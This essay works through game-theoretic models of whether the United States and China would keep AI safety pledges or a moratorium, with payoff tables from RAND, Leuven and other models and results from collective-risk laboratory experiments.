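*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, makes the strongest recent case that shared risk fails as a deterrent. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which prevented open war between the Cold War powers because a country that launched a surprise attack could expect retaliation. The article argues that the first country to build AGI could disarm its rival before the rival could respond. Only the winner would benefit, but everyone would share the risk of extinction, so Washington and Beijing would race even if they thought catastrophe likely, because they would regard certain defeat as worse.

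We can test that last claim about enmity (e) with the payoffs of the 2013 model. If a state must choose between certain defeat, worth 1 − e, and a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe, the gamble is better if the chance of catastrophe is below e. But if the rival is keeping a safety pledge, the alternative to cheating is a safe race that each side has an even chance of winning, worth 1 − e/2. Then, even if cheating guarantees victory barring a catastrophe, it is better only if the chance of catastrophe is below e/2.

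| Enmity | Highest risk worth taking to avoid certain defeat | Highest risk worth taking to cheat an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |

The article gives the example of a product with a 50% chance of exploding, which no ordinary company would build but a state might. For a state facing certain defeat, such a gamble makes sense only if enmity, e, is above 0.5. Against an honest rival, it only breaks even at full enmity. The objection holds if a government sees defeat as about as bad as catastrophe, or if it thinks the risk is small. The objection fails if the government expects a large risk and thinks it could live with defeat. Models that let catastrophe be worse than defeat, such as RAND's, allow for this last case.

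The article's argument is close to that of Tan, whose formal model also has a "suicide region" where states launch an AI although they expect to lose by it. States can do this without preferring ruin to defeat. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A state loses 10 by launching and 100 in a catastrophe, whichever side launched, and gains 50 if it launches a safe AI. It expects 25 − 50 − 10 = −35 if it launches and −50 if it waits while its rival launches, so it launches.

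In this example, defeat is 50 worse than winning for a state and catastrophe is 150 worse, so enmity, the ratio of the two, is only a third. The state launches only because it assumes its rival will launch.

In Tan's model, if the loser of the race were sure of 40% of the benefits of a safe AI, the prize would have to be worth more than 100, instead of 20, before either state rushed to launch. To make defeat less frightening, Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty promise to share the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the same idea using the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The promise would have to be credible, though, because a winner powerful enough to disarm its rival could also refuse to pay.

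How close e is to 1 for real governments is a political question, and officials' statements about losing the race are only partial evidence. Sam Roggeveen, who directs the Lowy Institute's International Security Program, thinks that whether AI development is a race at all depends on whether AI will be a weapon more important than nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle like the Second World War or a contest for advantage like the Cold War. In a contest for advantage, the loser expects to survive and compete again, so it still has much to lose in a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, similarly predicts that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

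## The RAND model: how large the shared risk must be

The 2013 model allows for teams that see defeat as no better than disaster, but many governments would probably think a global catastrophe much worse than coming second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which RAND published, helps show how much worse the catastrophe must be than losing before a state stops wanting to cheat. Its model has only four quantities.

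### The switch point

Two equal countries choose once, at the same time, between two ways of developing AGI. "Baseline" development keeps the usual precautions, while "accelerated" development goes faster by taking resources away from those precautions. Exactly one country gets AGI first. That country receives A, and the other receives B, the amount it can earn by adopting its rival's technology.

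If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, a value between zero and a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

The model contains no pledge, but we can suppose that both countries have promised to stick to baseline development, so a country that secretly accelerates is cheating. The last column below uses the invented values A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 30.

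| What the two countries do | Expected payoff | With the numbers put in |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B for each | 60 |
| One accelerates alone: the accelerator | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 46 |
| One accelerates alone: the baseline country | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c for each | 30 |

A country that accelerates beside an honest rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the extra 20 points are worth 16. Against this it must set c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

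(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and when the left side is smaller than c it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as an assurance game. With these numbers the switch comes at c = 16.

That is only a fifth of the gap between winning and losing, because cutting precautions raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If acceleration brought a 10% chance of catastrophe, each country's loss from the catastrophe would have to exceed 160, or twice the gap, to remove the temptation. If the chance were 1%, the loss would have to exceed twenty times the gap.

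The switch point also depends on the loser's payoff and the slower country's chance of winning. It would come at c = 8 if the loser received 60 instead of 20, or if the slower country had a 40% chance of winning. If that chance were only 10%, it would come at c = 32.

At c = 30, a rival's cheating lowers the complier's payoff from 60 to 14. Of that loss of 46, 30 comes from the shared risk and 16 from the rival's lead. If the complier had accelerated too, its payoff would have been 30, so it loses 16 by not matching the cheater. That 16 is the same for any value of c, while the total loss from the rival's cheating rises with c, reaching 116 at c = 100.

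### Why complying never beats matching a cheater

A high enough danger turned the pledge example into a harmony game, but no level of danger does so in the RAND model. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the whole of c, and a second accelerator adds nothing to it. The complier can then win back 16 by accelerating too. So a country that is sure its rival has cheated will also cheat, even if c is ten thousand.

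Abraham and colleagues describe a harmony game in their appendix, but by their algebra it arises only if the careful country is more likely to win the race or second place is worth more than first. They regard the first condition as a reversal of how a race normally works.

Two less exotic changes would also have this effect. One is to let a second accelerator add to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a possible extension. If two accelerators together lower each country's payoff by d, complying beside a cheater is the better choice when d − c is more than 16. With c at 30, d would have to exceed 46. In the pledge example at p = 0.4, the second untested system added 24 to each state's expected loss.

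In the RAND model, both countries lose c even if the careful one gets AGI first. The other change is to have them lose c only when an accelerating country gets there first. Each country's expected loss from the shared risk would then be 0.7c if one accelerated and c if both did. With the other numbers unchanged, complying would be the best reply to a complier once c passed about 23, and to a cheater once c passed about 53. A careful country would have a reason to stay careful, because there would be a 30% chance that its own safer system arrived first.

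The right version depends on the kind of disaster. A war that grew out of the race could hurt both countries whoever was ahead, while loss of control over the AGI would have to start with the country that built it.

### How sure a state must be of its rival

Above the switch point, a country does best to copy its rival, but it has to guess what the rival is doing. At c = 30, it gains 14 by complying rather than cheating if the rival complies and loses 16 if the rival cheats, so it should comply only if it is more than 53% confident that the rival will. With these values of A, B and x, the confidence it needs is 16 divided by c.

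| Shared cost c | Gain from complying beside a complier | Loss from complying beside a cheater | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 16 | 89% |
| 30 | 14 | 16 | 53% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 160 | 144 | 16 | 10% |

This is why an assurance game still needs verification, a way for each side to check what the other is doing. Verification changes only what a state believes about its rival, while a penalty changes the payoffs in the table. If a cheater expected to lose 10 in sanctions, the switch point would drop from 16 to 6.

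A very large shared risk can partly replace inspectors, because a state then complies even if it hardly trusts its rival. Abraham and colleagues note that in every game they analyse, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

### Many rounds and quick detection

Real states can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them gets AGI. In rounds without AGI, both collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. Game theorists have long known that players who meet indefinitely can deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate. AGI weakens that threat because it arrives only once, and a cheater may win before its rival retaliates.

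If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and each country has to pick one policy and stick to it, the smaller returns can decide whether the pledge holds. At c = 10, below the switch point, the pledge still holds if careful development earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would, perhaps because customers prefer tested systems. At c = 30, the pledge fails if accelerating alone earns over 1.56 more per round.

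The countries might instead follow a "grim trigger" strategy, where both keep to baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If we ignore the smaller returns, a cheater accelerates alone for only one round, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that round. Its lead is therefore worth 1.6 instead of 16, and the pledge holds for any c above 1.6.

All of this depends on how quickly the rival notices cheating. If it took five rounds to notice, c would have to exceed about 6.6, and if it took ten, about 10.4. If it never noticed, the switch point would return to 16. So fast detection could provide most of the deterrence for a pledge whose shared risk is too small to deter anyone in the one-round game.

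Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar view by a different calculation in *Part III* of their series on tamper-resistant AI chips. They value a kept agreement at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first state to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, so a breach would have to be detected almost immediately.

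Aarne and Petrie's 10% is a guess based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume that the danger would be greater without coordination. They also admit that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. If so, a cheater would have less to fear from starting a race and losing it, so their model somewhat understates the temptation to cheat.

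Relaxing the other simplifications that Abraham and colleagues list would have varying effects. The switch point would be lower if the country that comes second learned from the leader's mistakes, or if hasty work caused small accidents that turned the public against AI and slowed the hasty country down. Rivals may also be unequal, or there may be more than two of them. A greater prize may come with a greater danger, whereas the model treats A and c as unrelated.

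### Does a bigger prize mean a bigger danger?

Katzke and Futerman's case against racing, in *The Manhattan Trap*, depends on that last connection. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make the race self-defeating.

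If superintelligence brought such an advantage, losing control of it would be both more likely and more damaging. Gradual progress would let rivals keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn to control it. A rival that expected the winner to dominate it might attack the project before it was finished. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that a state will not build superintelligence if it believes its rival will not.

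In the RAND model, greater shared danger removes the temptation to cheat only if it grows faster than the benefit of winning. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might have a gap of 80 between winning and losing and a shared harm of 10. If both double, the lead from cheating is worth 32 and the shared harm is 20, so each side still gains by cheating.

Katzke and Futerman close the gap by assuming that states want only to survive. If nobody else is building superintelligence, such a state is already safe and has little use for it, so even a modest danger is reason enough to hold back. Their reasoning therefore holds against people who favour racing purely for self-defence.

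But some hope for faster growth, cures for diseases or lasting dominance, and Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei's call for "robust military superiority". A government with such aims would gain from winning even against a rival that held back, so, like any other cheater, it would have to weigh that gain against the danger.

The value of winning also determines how much verification an agreement needs. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, where racing alone is worth far less than mutual restraint, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But in their example where the United States fears a 10% chance of losing control, a controlled superintelligence seems as good as mutual restraint, so the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. Their claim that verification could be far from perfect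 fits the first case much better than the second.

They also suggest that two states might need little verification if each could show the other that it was rational and so had no reason to cheat. This seems hasty, because a rational state would cheat if it expected its rival to cheat. A state can know that its rival is rational without knowing what the rival expects.

Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid this problem, since a project would need huge data centres that a rival could observe from outside. A safety pledge would be harder to check, because both states would be allowed to build the data centres and satellite images wouldn't show whether either had run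 the safety tests.

### How much the winner would really gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to reach AGI could dominate the rest, because that might take a lead of many steps over rivals whose own AI was also advanced. Such a lead would be hard to keep because AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a state that was falling badly behind could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Explosive progress might create a big enough lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the result.

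By this argument, A − B in the RAND model is smaller. If A − B fell from 80 to 40, the switch point would fall from 16 to 8. The danger need not shrink as well, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count risks that don't depend on one side suddenly becoming dominant, such as a series of disruptions that together bring society down. Their case for restraint therefore depends less than Katzke and Futerman's on superintelligence being overwhelmingly powerful.

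Their payoff tables change the prisoner's dilemma described earlier in three steps. First, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, to reflect the dangers of a race. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because a worse outcome when both race does not deter a state from racing alone. Next, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, since winning may not bring dominance. A state is then indifferent between racing and holding back if its rival holds back. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

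The first of these changes could have had a larger effect. A state that races alone may also lose control of its AI, so its payoff should fall along with the others, as it does in the RAND model. The last change is more doubtful because the extra benefits arrive only if the two states cooperate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that this certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race. The one-round RAND model leaves out this effect because neither country sees the other's choice before making its own.

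### A 10% chance of doom

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure for how large the shared risk must be. Its author is a philosophy teacher who appears to write there as Ikaxas. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual deterrence can't prevent a race to AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

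The post compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone loses control with probability q, which costs everyone D, and otherwise wins W. Its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD, which is below zero when

q > W / (W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then D = 9W and the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's 50% is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

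The payoffs below use W = 10 and D = 90, and the loser of the race loses as much as the winner gains.

| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| One builds alone: the builder | 5 | −10 |
| One builds alone: the other side | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is an assurance game.

The ratio of nine is a guess. If doom were 4.5 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be about 18%. A commenter on the post objects that a leader might hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to them. The author replies that government decision-makers don't take this into account, though heads of AI companies might.

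For a safety pledge, the same ratio gives a lower threshold. Both sides still build AI, so a cheater gains only a better chance of coming first. If cheating raised that chance from 50% to 70%, as in the RAND example, but also created a risk of doom no matter who won, a risk of just over 4% would be enough to remove the temptation.

The post assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. This assumption doesn't affect the 10% threshold, which applies when only one side builds. But if a rival has already cheated, it means that a second builder adds no danger, as in the RAND model. The other side's best response is then to build too, unless doom is certain.

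The author accepts, in reply to another comment, that the result would change if the loser's system could also cause doom. Suppose it were as dangerous as the winner's and failed independently. With D = 9W, a state whose rival was building would do best not to build once the chance of doom passed 1 in 9, or about 11%. The game would be an assurance game only between 10% and 11%, and above that a state would do best to hold back whatever its rival did.

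The post also rightly notes that the fear of losing doesn't appear in the formula for the threshold. Fear of defeat, however strong, gives a state no reason to build if its rival won't. But the more a state fears defeat, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back. At a 20% chance of doom, a state with the payoffs in the table should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too. If defeat were as bad as doom, it would need to be 80% sure. Ash's worry about a rival building in secret is therefore a good argument for verification, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

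### When two governments disagree about the danger

All of these thresholds assume that both sides make the same estimate of the danger, and Abraham and colleagues say that differing perceptions could change the choices their model predicts. In the pledge example from the beginning, for instance, the cheater's engineers might put the chance that an untested system causes a catastrophe at 0.1, while the complier's engineers put it at 0.2.

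| | By the cheater's estimate (0.1) | By the complier's estimate (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater's payoff if it complies | −8 | −8 |
| Cheater's payoff if it cheats alone | 0 | −10 |
| What its cheating costs the complier | 20 | 30 |

The cheater estimates that it will gain 8, so it cheats. The complier estimates that it loses 30 and that cheating leaves its rival worse off too, so it can't see why its rival cheated. A state that assumes its rival shares its fears may therefore trust a rival that has already decided to cheat.

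If the complier learns that its rival is optimistic, both governments cheat and the pledge fails. At 0.2, the complier's best reply to a cheater is to cheat, which gives it a payoff of −36 instead of −38.

A cautious government may cheat just because its rival might be more optimistic about the danger. Suppose each government independently has a 70% chance of estimating the danger at 0.19 and a 30% chance of estimating it at 0.1, and neither knows the other's estimate. A government that estimates 0.1 will cheat. A government that estimates 0.19 would rather comply if its rival does, but it needs to be about 72% confident that the rival will. It can be at most 70% confident, because there is a 30% chance that the rival's estimate is 0.1, so it cheats too. There is a 49% chance that both governments estimate 0.19, and in that case they break a pledge that both would have preferred to keep.

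Inspections would preserve the pledge between two cautious governments, because each could see that the other was complying. They wouldn't change the mind of an optimistic government, which cheats because it expects to gain from it. That government would have to see evidence of the danger. If it accepted the estimate of 0.2, it would have no reason to cheat an honest rival, even without a penalty. Abraham and colleagues similarly think that incentives will favour acceleration until countries coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

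Rivals may find it hard to convince each other with such evidence, though. A state benefits when its rival slows down to run more tests, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and the rival knows this. An accident that both governments can investigate for themselves would probably persuade an optimist more than any warning from the other side.

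## The Leuven model: when one state leads and the other trails

Two governments that agree completely about the danger can still face different temptations to cheat if one of them is ahead. The RAND model leaves this out because its two countries start level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state lead and examines when two rival states would each find it in their own interest to join a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a May 2026 preprint, mostly by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and has not gone through peer review.

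### How the model works

The model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe is for each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
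- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how often the weaker state wins anyway.

A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If C were 0, these would be the payoffs of the 2013 race model, with W in place of enmity. But C can be much larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than a safe loss.

Each state either pauses or races, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's system. A pausing state has a safety level of 1, so its system never causes a catastrophe. A racing state has a safety level of 0.85, so its system causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it wins, but racing adds 0.15 to the state's capability.

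If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. At σ = 0.1, the leader's chance is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 0.1 and 88% with a gap of 0.2.

### The thresholds

Suppose a state's rival is pausing. Let P be the state's chance of winning if it pauses too, and R its chance if it races. Racing raises its chance of winning by R − P, and winning instead of losing is worth W. But racing also brings a catastrophe with probability 0.15R, which costs the state 1 + C, because it suffers C and loses a win worth 1. Pausing is therefore the best reply when

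0.15R(1 + C) ≥ W(R − P).

This is the same comparison as pL > c + g in the pledge example. The appendix to the preprint solves it for C. If Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B = 0.15/σ, a state pauses beside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))Q − 1,

and beside a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)Q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with Q. A laggard has a rival that will probably win, so it needs a worse catastrophe to keep it honest. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

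| | Lowest C for pausing beside a pausing rival | Lowest C for pausing beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes "trust", "preemption", "subversion" and "safe harmony". Three of them appear at C = 2.5 as the gap widens.

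With no gap, the states are in a trust game, which is their name for an assurance game.

| C = 2.5, no gap | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.12, 0.39 |
| A races | 0.39, −0.12 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Each state should pause if it is more than 61% confident that its rival will.

At a gap of 0.1, the only equilibrium is preemption, in which both states race. The leader would still pause if the laggard honestly paused too, but the laggard would race even if the leader honestly paused, and the leader would rather race than let the laggard get ahead.

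At a gap of 0.2, the outcome is subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's payoff comes first.

| C = 2.5, gap of 0.2 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.18 |
| Leader races | 0.46, −0.33 | 0.37, −0.27 |

The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does better by racing whatever the leader does.

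Safe harmony, where the only stable outcome is that both states pause, requires a larger C. It begins at C = 3.56 with a gap of 0.2 and at C = 8.86 with no gap. In the RAND model, no level of danger produced this outcome.

Roussel and colleagues say that preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, but their formulas show a more complicated pattern. Between equals, racing is the only stable outcome up to C = 1.59. It remains a possible outcome up to 8.86, although over most of that range two states that trusted each other could avoid it. At a gap of about 0.13, racing is the only stable outcome up to about 3.1. A moderate lead may therefore be worse for a pledge than either a close race or a large lead.

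### Why equal exposure does not mean equal temptation

In the subversion example, a catastrophe costs each state 2.5, yet only the laggard wants to cheat.

| Racing beside a pausing rival | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | Rises from 88% to 97% | Rises from 12% to 38% |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe | 14.6% | 5.7% |
| Change in payoff | −0.42 | +0.06 |

The leader would probably win anyway, so cutting corners gains it little and puts that likely win at risk. The laggard more than triples its chance of winning by cutting corners. It also creates less danger than the leader would, because the leader's safe system will still probably arrive first.

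This holds however far behind the laggard is. With a gap of 0.5, racing raises its chance of winning only from 0.7% to 2.9%, but the danger it creates is just as slight, and it still races at C = 2.5. C must be above about 4.2 before no laggard would cheat on a pausing leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that isn't very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. States in that model can wait until they have learned to reduce the risk, so a weak laggard has an alternative to taking it immediately. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who fell behind tended more towards unsafe choices.

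The assumption that only the winner's system matters also makes cheating by the laggard look less dangerous. If the laggard's unsafe system could still cause a catastrophe after it had lost the race, cheating would carry a 15% risk instead of 5.7%, and the cost needed to deter it would fall from 3.56 to about 1.3. Roussel and colleagues suggest letting the race continue after the first success as a possible extension of the model. A continuing race would not necessarily make the world safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because safety then becomes more of a public good. That result is about how the two states share responsibility for an existing danger, whereas the calculation above adds a new one.

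### What the leader loses, and why it keeps its word

When the laggard cheats, the leader's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.48. About 0.26 of this 0.40 loss comes from the leader's lower chance of winning and 0.14 from the risk of catastrophe. If the leader raced too, it would get only 0.37. So it does better to keep its promise even when it knows the laggard is cheating, although it bears most of the harm.

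That makes it hard for the leader to threaten retaliation credibly. If both raced, the laggard would get −0.27, far less than the 0.12 it gets when both pause, so it would keep its word if it expected the leader to respond by racing. But the laggard can work out that the leader would rather go on pausing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) states the general condition: after discovering a breach, a state will restart development only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk. Gan's model assumes that this condition holds, but in subversion it fails, so inspectors who caught the laggard would change nothing by themselves.

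A penalty or a payment could still stop the laggard from cheating. The laggard gains only 0.06 from it, so a penalty slightly above that would deter it if the penalty were sure to be imposed. The leader could also offer the laggard a little more than 0.06 to comply, and would save 0.40 by doing so. Like the airlines that could pay the most dangerous carrier to screen its bags, the leader would gain more than it paid, as long as it could check that the laggard complied.

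The model has one round, so it doesn't cover how long a leader could pause alone before being overtaken. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because at first 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's advances. A 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 29% chance of a global catastrophe, compared with 27% if both pause and 80% if neither does. These figures come from assumed inputs, but they suggest that a leader can get most of the benefit of a short pause without its rival, though the rival would overtake it if it paused for more than 12 months.

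A laggard that keeps advancing doesn't always ruin an agreement, either. In the restrained equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the trailing firm even has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. But the trailing firm adds no danger in that equilibrium, whereas a laggard in the Leuven model can win with an unsafe system.

### A smaller prize and a less predictable race

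Lowering W or raising σ makes a pause stable at lower values of C.

| | Equal rivals | Laggard 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.57 |

(The table gives the lowest C at which a state will pause beside a pausing rival.)

At C = 2.5 and σ = 0.1, the laggard in the subversion example stops cheating once W falls below about 0.77, that is, once a safe loser gets at least 23% of what the winner gets. A credible promise to share the gains could lower W that far.

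Greater uncertainty makes corner-cutting less useful, because an extra 0.15 of capability adds less to the chance of winning when the outcome depends more on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* similarly finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to settle the outcome.

σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their algebra the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. A government with that doubt might see less point in racing, but the model doesn't show this.

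### How much rests on the 15% figure

Roussel and colleagues justify a 15% risk by citing the 2023 survey of researchers that Aarne and Petrie used, and an earlier one. Their figure is higher than the usual 5% for human extinction because experts think wider catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are more likely. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, and the earlier survey found a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain.

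Neither survey measured the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, which the model requires. A general forecast about AI includes dangers that a pause would not remove, but in the model a state that pauses has no risk.

Lowering the risk from 15% to 5% raises the threshold for equal rivals from 1.59 to 2.93. The model also ties the speed gain to the risk, so a state that takes a third of the risk gets only a third of the extra speed. If racing kept its full speed gain but carried a 5% risk, the threshold would be 6.77. The 15% figure therefore supports few conclusions about real states. But the laggard's greater temptation doesn't depend on that figure, because in the formulas a laggard has a higher threshold than a leader at any level of risk.

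### Is the perceived cost rising?

A state acts on its own estimate of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the same year. They also cite one poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and another in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

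This is weak evidence about governments. Both polls are from spring 2023, so they can't show a trend. Signing a letter takes little effort, and voters' fears affect C only if leaders share them or expect to lose office over them. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation that published the letter.

Governments' actions are better evidence. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But a government can do all of this while racing, because none of it requires giving up a lead.

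Estimates of W may be rising too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the trailing state may estimate W at well below 1, which would weaken its temptation to cheat. Dung also co-wrote the Leuven preprint, so the two papers are not fully independent.

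*The Selfish Moratorium*, a preprint from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh its potential downsides.

### Promising to pause and promising to test

The preprint is about a moratorium, but in its model two states that both pause still finish the race, and one of them wins with a safe system. The model also includes no penalty for delay, although a real moratorium would postpone the medical and economic benefits of AI. Keeping a testing pledge would mean giving up less. A state would also gain less by cheating on a testing pledge, because skipping tests saves only the time they would have taken, whereas building secretly during a moratorium lets a state advance while its rival makes no progress.

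To see how these differences matter, suppose that keeping a moratorium lowers each state's payoff by 0.05 and keeping a testing pledge lowers it by 0.01, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The table again gives the lowest C at which a state keeps its word to an honest rival.

| | Equal rivals | Laggard 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 2.00 | 4.44 |
| Testing pledge, same speed gain from cheating | 1.67 | 3.74 |
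| Testing pledge, a third of the speed gain | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Testing pledge, a third of the speed gain and a 5% risk | 3.26 | 7.03 |

Making compliance less burdensome helps a little, and it helps the laggard more than equal rivals. The smaller speed gain helps much more, and at C = 2.5 it makes the laggard comply instead of cheat. But in the last row the whole advantage disappears, because skipping the tests is also less dangerous and the cheater has less to fear from its own system. A testing pledge is therefore easier to keep than a moratorium only if the tests would catch faults that are likely to cause a catastrophe.

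The longer a moratorium has lasted, the faster a cheating follower can catch up, because the leader's best system stays where it is while both states' computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it waits a year before cheating and 5.7 months if it waits two. Under a testing pledge, by contrast, a follower that skips its tests has to catch up with a leader that is still advancing.

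## Laboratory games: whether people hold back when everyone can lose

In the models above, each state works out which choice is best for it and then makes it. Experimenters have tested whether people in similar positions, playing for small sums of real money, hold back when carelessness could make everyone lose. Much of this work comes from research on climate change, where countries also face a disaster that none of them can prevent alone.

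### A common target and a shared risk

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept the money they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left in ten of the groups, a 50% chance in another ten and a 10% chance in the remaining ten.

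A fair share of the target was €20 per player, or €2 a round.

| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each player expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, players were better off ignoring the target, and at 50% they had nothing to gain on average by reaching it. Failure at these levels was therefore not a sign of recklessness. The players had a strong selfish reason to cooperate only at 90%.

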